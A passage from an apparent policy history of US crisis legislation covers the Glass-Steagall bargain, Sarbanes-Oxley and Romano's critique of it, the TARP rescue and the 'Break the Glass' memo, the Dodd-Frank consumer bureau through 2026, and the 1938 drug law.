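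The bargain between Glass and Steagall probably made the larger difference. Glass had a bill that the Senate had already passed once, and Steagall chaired the committee that would handle it in the House. Each needed the other's support more than he needed to defeat the part he disliked. Steagall's demand for deposit insurance is well documented, but it is less clear that he objected to separating commercial from investment banking. He may have just cared about it less than Glass did. Roosevelt could have vetoed the bill, but he would have lost the banking reforms along with the insurance.

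The emergency law did not need such a trade. Hoover's officials had helped to write it and Roosevelt submitted it, so neither party's leaders had a rival draft, and nobody had time to write one. It passed as Herweg and colleagues would predict for a finished text. The June law better fits Øvald's account of continued bargaining. After more than a year of criticism, Glass's draft still needed a major addition that he had opposed in order to pass.

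The addition of deposit insurance may have mattered more than the original bill. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in their history of American money, called it the most important structural change in banking to come out of the panic. Bank suspensions averaged 1,699 a year from 1930 to 1932 and 45 a year from 1934 to 1940. Insurance was not the only cause of that fall, since many of the weakest banks had already closed when it began.

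## Corporate accounting: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

The House and Senate sponsors of the Banking Act of 1933 each gave the other something he wanted. In 2002, after the scandal at the energy company Enron, the two houses again had different bills, this time on corporate accounting, but the House accepted nearly all of the Senate's after the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that its accounts were false. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, 240 days after Enron filed for bankruptcy and 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure. Legal scholars have argued ever since over whether the Act was a good law and whether laws passed in a crisis should expire automatically.

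### Two frauds and two bills

Enron used partnerships that it left out of its accounts to hide debts and failing investments, which made it look richer than it was. Its finance chief ran some of these partnerships for his own profit. In autumn 2001 the company had to correct several years of reported earnings, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it.

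WorldCom, which Andersen also audited, committed a simpler fraud. It paid other phone companies to carry calls over their lines, which is an everyday expense, but it recorded billions of dollars of these payments as long-term investments. A company deducts an expense from its profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over many years, so WorldCom could report profits while it was losing money.

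Nineteen committees and subcommittees of Congress held hearings on Enron and financial reporting, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. The Republican-controlled House passed a bill by Michael Oxley of Ohio on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. The bill created a regulator for auditors but left the regulator's design to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees American securities markets. Democrats had offered a stricter text, which lost by 202 votes to 219. Many of them then voted for Oxley's bill, perhaps because opposing it would have been hard to explain in an election year.

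Democrats controlled the Senate by a single seat because James Jeffords of Vermont had left the Republican Party in 2001, which also made Paul Sarbanes of Maryland chairman of the Banking Committee (SEC Historical Society). Sarbanes needed months to find a majority for his own, broader bill. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano (2005) reports in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that Republicans on the committee proposed more than 100 amendments, most of them from Phil Gramm of Texas. Sarbanes dropped a clause on stock options to satisfy his own party. He won over Michael Enzi of Wyoming, the Senate's only certified public accountant and the sponsor of a Republican alternative, by agreeing that accountants could hold up to two seats on the new regulator's board. The committee approved the bill on 18 June by 17 votes to 4 (Congressional Record, 2002).

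Even then, Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, could offer only a vote some time after the August recess, and opponents thought that public anger about Enron had passed. WorldCom disclosed its fraud on 25 June, a week after the committee vote. Daschle then moved the debate to July and predicted that the bill would get 80 votes. CNN (2002) reported that the Senate passed it on 15 July by 97 votes to none.

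Gramm had urged fellow Republicans to support the Senate bill so that they could negotiate with the House, where "we can get the bill we need in the end". The plan failed when WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July and the S&P 500 share index fell two days later to its low point, more than a third below its level of a year earlier. Negotiators from the two houses adopted the Senate's text almost unchanged and added the longer prison terms from the House. Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 854* records that the House approved the result by 423 votes to 3 on 25 July. The Senate approved it the same day by 99 to none. The law has Oxley's name and his bill's number, but the Senate had replaced every word after the opening formula, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3763*.

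Whether the Sarbanes bill counts as a prepared draft depends on whether the crisis is dated from Enron's collapse or WorldCom's disclosure. Sarbanes and his staff wrote the bill after Enron collapsed, partly in response, but finished it before WorldCom's disclosure. By then it also had some support across factions, since six of the committee's ten Republicans had voted for it. Among business groups, the Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members are small firms, opposed it. The accounting profession preferred Oxley's bill but had lost its influence when Enron's audits failed.

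Sarbanes's draft made a large difference because a weaker alternative bill was available. CNN noted that Republicans, including Bush, had favoured Oxley's House bill for months. If Sarbanes's committee had still been deadlocked when WorldCom's fraud became public, Oxley's bill would have been the only text either house had approved. Congress would probably have passed it with heavier criminal penalties and left the SEC to decide how strictly to regulate auditors.

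### Where the provisions came from

| Provision | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | A new body sets audit standards, inspects the auditors of listed companies and disciplines them | Proposal by the SEC's chairman in early 2002; the Senate wrote its structure into law |
| Auditor independence | Auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit | SEC campaign of 1999–2000; Congress had studied the idea in the 1970s |
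| Independent audit committees | Every director who oversees the audit must be independent of management | Stock exchange rules of 1999, which allowed exceptions |
| Officers' certification | The chief executive and finance chief vouch for the company's reports | Practice abroad; Bush's plan of March 2002 |
| Section 404 | Managers report each year on the company's internal controls, and its auditor checks their report | Extension of a 1977 duty to have such controls; a 1991 law had a similar rule for larger banks |
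| Ban on loans to executives | Companies may not lend to their directors or senior officers, with an exception for ordinary bank lending | Senate floor amendment of July 2002 |

The rule on auditor independence followed an earlier attempt by Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Bill Clinton, to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Levitt believed that an accounting firm earning high consulting fees from a client might overlook faults in the client's accounts. The profession resisted with support from both parties in Congress, which its lawyer, Harvey Pitt, helped to organise. With Clinton's term about to end, Levitt settled in November 2000 for a partial ban and a duty to disclose the fees. The ban did not cover the design of financial information systems or internal auditing.

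By 2002 Pitt was the SEC's chairman, and Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, were advising the Democrats who wrote the new bills. Senator Paul Wellstone told colleagues that Levitt's earlier solution "looked a lot like what is in this bill". Romano uses Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs to explain Levitt's success. The accounting profession stopped opposing a ban on the two missing services, and even Oxley's bill included one.

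Turner also suggested the certification rule, at a Senate hearing, and a week later Bush included a version of it in a ten-point plan. The House committee voted 30 to 29 against a Democratic amendment to add the rule to Oxley's bill. But the SEC did not need a new law, and in late June it ordered the largest companies to certify their accounts. Those companies would have had to do this even without the Act, which extended the duty to every listed company.

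Congress hardly considered the Act's ban on company loans to executives. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had borrowed huge sums from their employers. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, recommended that companies disclose such loans and ask shareholders to approve the largest. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about this, and only one wanted a ban. His bill therefore required disclosure. On 9 July Bush called on company boards to stop lending to officers, and three days later Senator Charles Schumer proposed banning the loans by law. The Senate agreed without debate or a recorded vote. The ban is the clearest example in the Act of a provision added in the crisis, though the heavier criminal penalties drew far more attention. In the Senate's July debate, 23 senators spoke about penalties and six about loans.

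### Romano's case against the Act

Romano argues that policy entrepreneurs recycled old ideas that had little to do with why Enron failed and that research did not support. She concentrates on four provisions: independent audit committees, the limits on auditors' other services, the loan ban and certification. She leaves out the oversight board because it did not interfere in how companies govern themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes disclosure as the cornerstone of American securities regulation. State law had traditionally governed questions such as who sits on a board committee, and no state required any of the four practices.

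Romano reviewed 16 studies of audit committees. Ten found that complete independence improved neither a company's performance nor the quality of its accounts, and one had inconsistent results. Five reported a benefit, but she considers three of them unreliable because their methods were flawed. A few studies suggested that having a member with financial expertise mattered more than complete independence. The Act requires independence, but companies need only disclose whether they have a financial expert on the committee.

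She found 25 studies of auditors' other services. Most measured how much a company paid its auditor for such work and then looked for signs of a poor audit, such as later corrections to the accounts. Fifteen found no connection, and one found none among the five largest accounting firms. Three found that the services went with better audits. The other six found some harm, one of them in only one version of its model. The result of the best-known of these six, by Richard Frankel and colleagues, did not hold up when other researchers refined its method. A panel that Levitt himself had requested reached a similar conclusion in 2000. It reviewed 126 audits, including 37 in which the auditor had also done other work besides tax advice. It found no case in which that work had harmed the audit, and concluded that it had helped in about a quarter of them.

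There was less evidence on the other two provisions. One study of executive loans found that a loan to buy 100 shares raised the executive's holding by eight shares on average. Romano takes this as a sign that loans can align managers' interests with those of shareholders, and she calls the ban "self-evidently a public policy error". An increase of eight shares is weak support for such a strong verdict, and the study did not examine whether the loans were worth their cost. Two other studies examined how share prices reacted when companies certified their accounts under the SEC's order. One found no effect and the other found a positive effect for banks that certified early. Romano accepts that these results are inconclusive.

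Romano's criticism of the process is convincing. The House and Senate committees heard 63 witnesses at 17 hearings, and only five mentioned any data on whether auditors' other services damaged audits. Turner sent the Senate committee the study by Frankel and colleagues but none that contradicted it. The committee heard from no business groups. Much of the research appeared after the Act, as Romano acknowledges, but enough was already available on audit committees and auditors' other services to justify a discussion.

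The studies prove less than she suggests. They compare typical companies, while Congress wanted to prevent rare disasters. If consulting fees corrupted one audit in several hundred, an average would probably not reveal it, even though that audit could be of a company like Enron. They also define harm narrowly. Investors may avoid a market in which auditors appear to depend on their clients, even if most audits are sound. Still, legislators should have had to make this argument before imposing a rule on every listed company, and almost none did.

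In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006), a law professor who defended the Act, concedes that its drafting was uneven and that Congress had not examined it in the usual way, but he believes it improved the way companies were run. He attributes the fierceness of the attacks partly to a theory then popular among academics, that competition between states produces good corporate law and federal rules can only interfere. Romano holds a view of this kind, and she wanted the four provisions to become optional.

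The loan ban complicates her complaint about recycled ideas, because it was the newest of the four provisions and had received the least scrutiny. The rules on auditors and audit committees had been in dispute long enough for researchers to test them. Preparing a proposal before a crisis gives a legislature the chance to examine it, but in 2002 hardly anyone did.

### Whether crisis laws should expire

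In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano later extended her argument to American financial regulation in general. She argues that Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, and so adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The law is also bound to have flaws, she argues, because markets change in ways nobody can predict, but the American system of checks and balances makes the law very hard to amend or repeal.

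Her remedy is the sunset clause, according to *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), The Regulatory Review's summary of her paper "Regulating in the Dark". A law that responds to a financial crisis, and the regulations under it, would expire after five or six years. Congress would write the review criteria into the original law, and legislators would return to the subject with better information and less public anger. Sunset clauses would loosen what she calls the "institutional stickiness of the status quo".

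John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts that reform follows crashes but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, and each has too little at stake to spend much time on politics. Banks, accounting firms and company managers are fewer, and each has much to gain from weaker rules, so in ordinary years they usually win. A crash briefly makes enough voters angry for reformers to pass a law, but once attention fades the industry weakens it through lobbying. On this view a sunset clause would favour the industry, because the law would come up for renewal just when its supporters had stopped paying attention.

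Romano and Coffee agree that securities regulation tends to follow crashes, and other research supports them. Stuart Banner, whose work Romano cites, found that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, new securities regulation came only after share prices had fallen. Romano and Coffee disagree about whether legislatures make better decisions when frightened or calm. Romano expects a calm Congress to listen to evidence, while Coffee expects it to listen to lobbyists. Congress can do both in the same year, so the dispute is hard to settle from general principles.

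The effect of an expiry date depends largely on who would suffer if the law lapsed. The temporary airways board's expiry date worked in favour of a permanent aviation agency, but the expiry of Sarbanes-Oxley would have relieved the companies with the strongest reason to lobby against it. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would avoid this problem, but Congress could ignore the findings.

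### What happened to section 404

Section 404 is the best test of these arguments because it soon became the most expensive part of the Act. Under it, managers and auditors had to document and test thousands of internal controls, which are routines that stop errors and theft, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another makes it.

Romano uses a survey published in January 2004 by the professional association of finance executives. Companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on consultants, software and additional audit fees, while those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. As a share of revenue, the expected cost was about 15 times as high for the small companies. Only ten small companies replied, so their figure is rough, but other evidence was consistent with it. A survey of firms that had left the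 stock market put the annual cost of being a public company at $900,000 before the Act and $1.95 million after it. Another study found that such departures nearly doubled, mostly among smaller firms.

The first reports under section 404 cost more than many companies had forecast. Some of that was the one-off expense of setting up the system. In 2007 the oversight board replaced its auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the greatest risks. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for the smallest listed companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

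The benefits are harder to measure. Accounting researchers later found that companies reporting weak controls tended to have less reliable accounts, and that the accounts improved after the companies fixed the weaknesses. Investors therefore seem to learn something useful from the reports. Nobody has produced an accepted estimate of what this information is worth, partly because the Act covered nearly all listed companies at once and left few similar companies for comparison, and partly because the frauds it may have prevented do not appear in any data.

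Romano was right that Congress had paid too little attention to the cost for small companies. But regulators and Congress both relaxed the rule within eight years, without a sunset clause, so it was easier to change than her theory predicts. Coffee can point out that every major change went in the direction companies wanted. Yet the exemption also went to the firms with the heaviest burden, as a fair review might have recommended. Lobbying and evidence both favoured this result, so we cannot tell from this episode which of them produced it.

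A sunset clause of the length Romano proposed, five to six years, would have expired between July 2007 and July 2008, and the exact date could have determined whether section 404 survived. In July 2007 companies were complaining that the Act drove foreign firms to list in London, and Congress might have let the section lapse for everyone. A year later banks were failing, and few members would have voted to weaken a law against false accounts.

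## The financial crisis of 2008: the bank rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress responded to the bank failures of 2008 with two laws. President George W. Bush signed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. It let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on a bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, a general reform of financial regulation, on 21 July 2010, 674 days after the bankruptcy. Treasury officials had written a memo about a possible rescue five months before Lehman failed, and a law professor had proposed the Dodd-Frank Act's best-known agency in a 2007 magazine article, but neither the memo nor the article was a bill.

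### The "Break the Glass" memo

In 2008 banks held huge amounts of mortgage-backed securities, which pay their owners from the repayments on thousands of home loans. House prices were falling, more borrowers were defaulting, and nobody could say what the securities were worth. Every loss on these securities reduced a bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. In March the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed within days, and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to J. P. Morgan.

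Phillip Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, and Neel Kashkari, an adviser to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, wrote a memo on what to do if the crisis worsened. Its name, "Break the Glass", referred to a fire alarm behind glass. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls that the memo went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. His former colleagues Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, date the work from February, when Paulson asked his staff to explore options with the Federal Reserve. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took Swagel and Kashkari to show the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, in April.

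The memo listed four options. The Treasury could buy the banks' bad assets, insure the banks against losses on them, or buy shares in the banks. It could also refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer people would default and the securities would recover. Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund, when one estimate put American institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion. Paulson preferred to buy the assets because he disliked the idea of the government owning banks.

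All four options needed new legislation, and the Treasury did not ask for it. The economy was still growing, and the tax rebates Congress had approved in February were only starting to reach households. The Democratic leaders of Congress also distrusted Bush's White House. Swagel thought it "unimaginable" that Congress would give a Treasury secretary such a fund in those conditions. Jester and colleagues add that a refused request might have set off the collapse the Treasury feared. Paulson and Bernanke would therefore have to wait until they could truthfully tell Congress that the financial system was about to fail, and by then it might be too late to save it.

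Events that July suggest the Treasury had judged Congress correctly. In 2006 Paulson had tried and failed to get Congress to strengthen the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market. Their share prices fell sharply in the summer of 2008, and on 13 July he asked for the regulatory powers again, along with authority to lend to the companies and invest in them. With the danger now visible, Congress passed the law within 17 days.

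### The three-page bill

Lehman failed on Monday, 15 September, and the next day the Federal Reserve lent money to the insurer AIG to keep it from failing too. A large money market fund had lost so much on Lehman's debt that its shares fell below their fixed price of $1. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from such funds that month. Large companies relied on the funds for short-term loans, and some told the Treasury that they might not be able to pay their staff.

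On 17 September Paulson told his officials that any large rescue must have Congress's explicit endorsement. He and Bernanke met congressional leaders the following evening. The Treasury sent its bill on Saturday, 20 September, according to Swagel, though Jester and colleagues give the date as 18 September, the day of the meeting. The three-page bill would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion over two years buying "mortgage-related assets" from American financial institutions, on whatever terms the secretary chose. His decisions could "not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Swagel writes that the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, and he came to see its brevity as a mistake.

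In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm urges people who worry about AI to prepare policies before a crisis. The post gives TARP as an example, claiming that the rescue law followed a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. That appears to confuse the bill with the memo. A timeline in Swagel's paper places the drafting of the legislation after the failures of Lehman and AIG. Swagel was defending the Treasury's preparations, so he had good reason to mention any earlier draft of the bill, but he mentions only the memo. The contents also differ, because the memo offered four options and a smaller fund, while the bill proposed only one of those options.

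An official may have kept some statutory wording from the spring, though neither account from inside the Treasury suggests it. From the available evidence, officials seem to have spent months choosing a remedy and only days drafting the law. A full bill drafted in advance, with provisions on oversight and executive pay, might have spared them some of the fight that followed. But circulating one before September would have been dangerous, because if it had leaked, investors would have learned that the Treasury expected banks to fail.

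### Defeat and enactment

Leaders of both parties agreed on a longer text late on 27 September. Two days later, five weeks before an election, the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of Republicans and 95 Democrats voted against it. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent that day.

The Senate revived the bill and added tax breaks, clean-energy incentives and disaster relief, which lengthened it to 451 pages and added about $150 billion to the estimated cost. It also temporarily raised the limit on insured bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. The Senate passed the bill on 1 October by 74 votes to 25, and the House followed on 3 October by 263 to 171. The 58 additional votes in the House came from both parties. Fear after the market's fall and the benefits in the Senate's text both gave members a reason to switch, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

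Congress granted the core of the Treasury's request, authorising $700 billion and leaving most decisions to the secretary, but it released the money in instalments, with $250 billion available at once. It also added a sunset clause, under which the power to buy assets would end on 31 December 2009 unless the Treasury extended it, according to Mondaq's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008).

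The ban on court review led Congress to add oversight, the opposite of what the Treasury had wanted. Congress created several bodies to watch the programme, including a special inspector general and a congressional panel, and Swagel recalls colleagues joking that more people would oversee TARP than run it. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* found that these bodies' duties overlapped and counted 18 types of compulsory report, none of which had to disclose how the recipients used the money. Congress might have noticed that gap if it had had more time.

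The law professors Posner and Vermeule compare the rescue with the laws that followed the September 11 attacks. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times, but the Bush administration asserted its authority less aggressively in 2008. Posner and Vermeule attribute this to the administration's loss of popularity and credibility since 2001, and to how visibly a bank rescue benefits some people at the expense of others. The second reason may apply to other industries in which a few firms would receive most of the help.

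### From bad assets to bank shares

The Treasury had asked for money to buy mortgage assets, but within ten days of the Act it was preparing to buy shares in banks. The Act allowed this because it defined "troubled asset" in two ways. The first definition covered mortgages and securities based on them. The second covered any other financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, considered necessary for the stability of financial markets. Bank shares counted as financial instruments, and the Treasury later used the second definition to rescue car manufacturers as well.

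Buying the bad assets turned out to be slow. Each of the more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities had its own pool of loans, and the Treasury expected to run only small test auctions before the end of the year. It was also a weak way to strengthen banks, because a purchase adds to a bank's capital only if the price is above the asset's value in the bank's accounts. By contrast, Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar invested in a bank could support between $8 and $12 of lending.

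Officials worked out the terms between 9 and 13 October, and on the 13th Paulson presented them to the heads of the nine largest banks. The Treasury set aside $250 billion to buy preferred stock, the kind of share the government had bought under the emergency law of 1933. The shares carried almost no voting rights and paid 5 percent a year for five years. The rate then rose to 9 percent to encourage banks to buy them back. The government had no power to force a healthy bank to take the money, so it made the terms generous.

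Swagel insists that the bill was not a trick and that Paulson truly intended to buy the bad assets. He also says that no House Republicans would have voted for a proposal to buy bank shares, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. But Jester and colleagues had wanted broad authority from the start because they doubted that asset purchases would be enough. Between the House defeat and the final vote, they and Bernanke told Paulson that the Treasury would most likely have to invest in banks directly, and Paulson agreed and told Bush so. Paulson's original request was probably sincere, but by 3 October he had reason to expect to spend the money in a way that many members did not realise they were approving.

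The rescue eased the strain on lending between banks. In early October banks were charging each other almost 3.5 percentage points above a nearly risk-free rate for one-month loans, and this gap soon fell to about one point. The share purchases were not the only cause, because the government had begun to guarantee new bank debt at the same time. On 12 November Paulson announced that the Treasury would not buy bad assets at all. By then public opinion had turned against TARP, and officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money.

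The memo's influence was probably modest. Bankers had been recommending asset purchases for months, so Paulson would most likely have proposed them anyway. Officials had worked on plans to invest alongside private shareholders, but private investors disappeared and officials had to devise the final terms in four days. The memo's main benefit was that senior people at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had already argued about the alternatives by the time markets froze.

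### The consumer bureau

The proposal for a consumer agency came from outside the government. In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, made the case for one in "Unsafe at Any Rate," an article in the journal *Democracy*. She pointed out that Americans couldn't buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but could easily get a mortgage with the same chance of forcing them out of their home. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission kept dangerous toasters off the market, and Warren wanted a similar commission for mortgages, credit cards and other loans. At the time, several bank regulators shared the job of protecting borrowers, but their main concern was whether the banks were financially sound.

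Warren's article proposed an agency but did not include the definitions and penalties that a statute would need. Democratic senators introduced a bill based on her model in March 2009, and that June the Obama administration proposed a Consumer Financial Protection Agency as part of a wider reform. The idea also had some Republican support. In March 2008, Paulson's Treasury had recommended moving consumer protection to a separate regulator in its long-term blueprint for financial regulation. Without Warren, a Democratic Congress might well have tightened the rules on mortgages, but it would probably have left the existing bank regulators to enforce them.

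Banks fought the new agency, and Congress changed it considerably. In 2009, House Democrats dropped the administration's proposal to let the agency require lenders to offer simple, standard products. Car dealers won an exemption for most of their lending, and existing regulators continued to examine banks with $10 billion or less in assets. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, put the agency inside the Federal Reserve while negotiating with the Republican Bob Corker, who later voted against the bill.

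The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him only for misconduct or neglect. The bureau could draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit, instead of depending on Congress for its annual budget. Its supporters hoped this arrangement would protect it from a hostile majority in Congress.

### The Volcker rule and the votes

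The Volcker rule bars banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. It is named after Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who argued that banks should not gamble with deposits the government insures, because taxpayers may have to cover the losses. The rule restored a small part of the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial from investment banking, which Congress had largely abandoned by 1999.

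Volcker chaired a group of senior financiers and officials that recommended limits of this kind in January 2009. Obama endorsed the rule only a year later, two days after the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to end debate. Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin turned the rule into statutory language. It was added during the crisis, although the idea behind it was much older. Critics objected that most of the losses in 2008 came from mortgages and securities built on them, and that neither Bear Stearns nor Lehman was a commercial bank.

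The House passed the final Dodd-Frank Act by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Only three Republicans in each house supported it. The bill had no votes to spare in the Senate, so each of the three Republicans there had great bargaining power. One of them, Scott Brown, used his to secure an exception that lets a bank invest up to 3 percent of its core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds.

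The Act left much of its content to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that agencies had to write, and more than a third were unfinished five years later. The Volcker rule shows why the work was slow. The Act barred banks from buying bonds to gamble on the price but let them stock up on bonds to serve customers, and the two trades look alike. Five agencies had to agree on how to tell them apart, and they received more than 18,000 comments on their proposal. They finished in December 2013, more than two years after the deadline, and banks did not have to comply fully until 2015. Congress exempted most smaller banks in 2018, with some Democratic votes, and regulators relaxed the rule for the others in 2019 and 2020. Coffee, in his dispute with Romano, had expected industry to get rules loosened once attention faded.

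### The bureau in 2025 and 2026

The rule has survived in a weaker form, but the consumer bureau came close to shutting down. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop work and closed its headquarters. A year later the campaign group Consumer Reports counted more than 22 abandoned enforcement cases and 67 withdrawn guidance documents (*CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown*, 2026). Consumer Reports opposes the cuts, but the bureau's own figures also show reduced enforcement. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it started one public enforcement action, closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations and ended 16 existing orders against companies, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026).

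The bureau says it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims, but it is also still writing rules. Mondaq's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists 20 planned rulemakings. Many of these would loosen regulation, which still requires some of the agency's staff.

Courts have prevented the largest job cuts at the bureau. In June 2026 a federal appeals court stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*), but it also sent the dispute back to the trial judge and kept the appeal open (Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update*, July 2026). The judge then approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to suspend the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September the Senate Banking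 Committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, 13 to 11 along party lines (Mondaq, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB*).

The provision meant to protect the bureau's funding was later used to challenge it. Under the Act, the bureau draws on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Federal Reserve was making a profit every year when Congress wrote that provision, but it began to run losses after interest rates rose in 2022. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "earnings" meant profits and that the bureau therefore had nothing to draw on. The acting director, Russell Vought, declined to ask for more money. Dodd and his House co-sponsor, Barney Frank, who had both left Congress, asked a court to reject this reading, according to the January issue of Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

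Three district courts have since rejected that interpretation, the latest in September 2026 (National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026)). They held that the phrase means all the Federal Reserve's income before expenses. In the third case, which 22 states and the District of Columbia brought, a court also found a breach of the Constitution for the first time (Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026)). However, the budget act of July 2025, which Congress passed without a single Democratic vote, cut the maximum the bureau may draw by nearly half.

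### Whether narrow support made the bureau fragile

Republicans opposed the bureau from the beginning. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any director until Congress replaced the post with a commission and took control of the budget. The Senate did not confirm the first director until 2013. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will, which allowed a new president to install an acting director who would stop the bureau's work within days. A law with Republican co-authors would probably not have faced such persistent opposition.

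Wider support might not have protected the bureau in 2025. Warren's model for it, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, was created in 1972 by a law that a Democratic Congress passed and a Republican president signed. The commission also had several members, as Republicans wanted for the bureau, but President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in May 2025. The Supreme Court has since overruled the 1935 precedent that protected members of such commissions from dismissal, as Ballard Spahr's July issue notes. Also in 2025, House Republicans voted to abolish the accounting oversight board that Congress had created almost unanimously in 2002, and only the Senate's rules for budget bills prevented its abolition.

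Narrow support therefore explains fairly well why a Republican president wanted to close the bureau, but how close he came to doing it had more to do with presidential power over agencies in general. The bureau's statute has lasted longer than its enforcement work. Repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate under ordinary rules, and Republicans have never had them. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), written after Democrats won both houses in November, suggests that the bureau could regain its former stature from January 2029, when the next president takes office.

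Dodd could perhaps have won more Republican votes in 2010 by agreeing to make the consumer bureau a commission with an annual budget from Congress. But Republicans took control of the House the following January, and a bureau that depended on them for money might have been weak for most of the next decade. The bureau that was created did not need an annual budget from Congress, and by its own count it obtained about $20 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers before 2025.

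## Medicines: the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938

Elizabeth Warren modelled her consumer bureau on an agency that kept dangerous products off the market. Before 1938 no federal agency could keep most dangerous medicines off the market. A company could sell a new drug without testing it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Agriculture Department, could act only afterwards and on narrow grounds. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the American Medical Association learned that a liquid medicine was killing patients. Most of the Act came from a bill that had by then been before Congress for five years, but the requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it did not.

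### What the 1906 law left legal

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 barred adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from trade between states. A drug was adulterated if it fell below the strength or purity its seller claimed. It was misbranded if its label gave false information about the contents or failed to disclose alcohol, narcotics and certain other substances. The Act therefore did not stop a seller from selling a poison under an honest label.

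In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the labelling rules covered false statements about what a drug was, but not about what it could cure. Congress responded a year later by banning curative claims that were both false and fraudulent, so the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive (Lehnhard, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, 1973). *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939) shows that this was extremely hard. Prosecutors failed to convict the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it instead of insulin. In another case the government spent ten years and $75,000 to get tuberculosis claims removed from the label of a product once sold as a horse liniment.

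### A bill from inside the agency

Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, started work on a new law in March 1933. He asked the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, about the existing law's weaknesses, got Roosevelt's approval and assembled a drafting group of FDA officials, department lawyers and three outside lawyers. One of the three, a law professor named Cavers, admits to being a biased judge of the result but is frank about the group's mistakes.

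The group met with the drug and food industries in late April but showed them no text, because it had only parts of a draft and wanted to introduce a bill before the session ended. Cavers later thought it should have waited and circulated the finished draft. It could then have made some of the changes that industry later forced on it, and avoided a suspicion that never fully went away. The War Department made a similar mistake with its atomic energy bill 12 years later.

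The group also had instructions to leave the FDA as it was, a policing body that looked for violations after they had happened. After the Act passed, Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but he concluded from the bill's difficulties that Congress would not have accepted one. He also doubted that scientists and officials could yet make a comprehensive system work.

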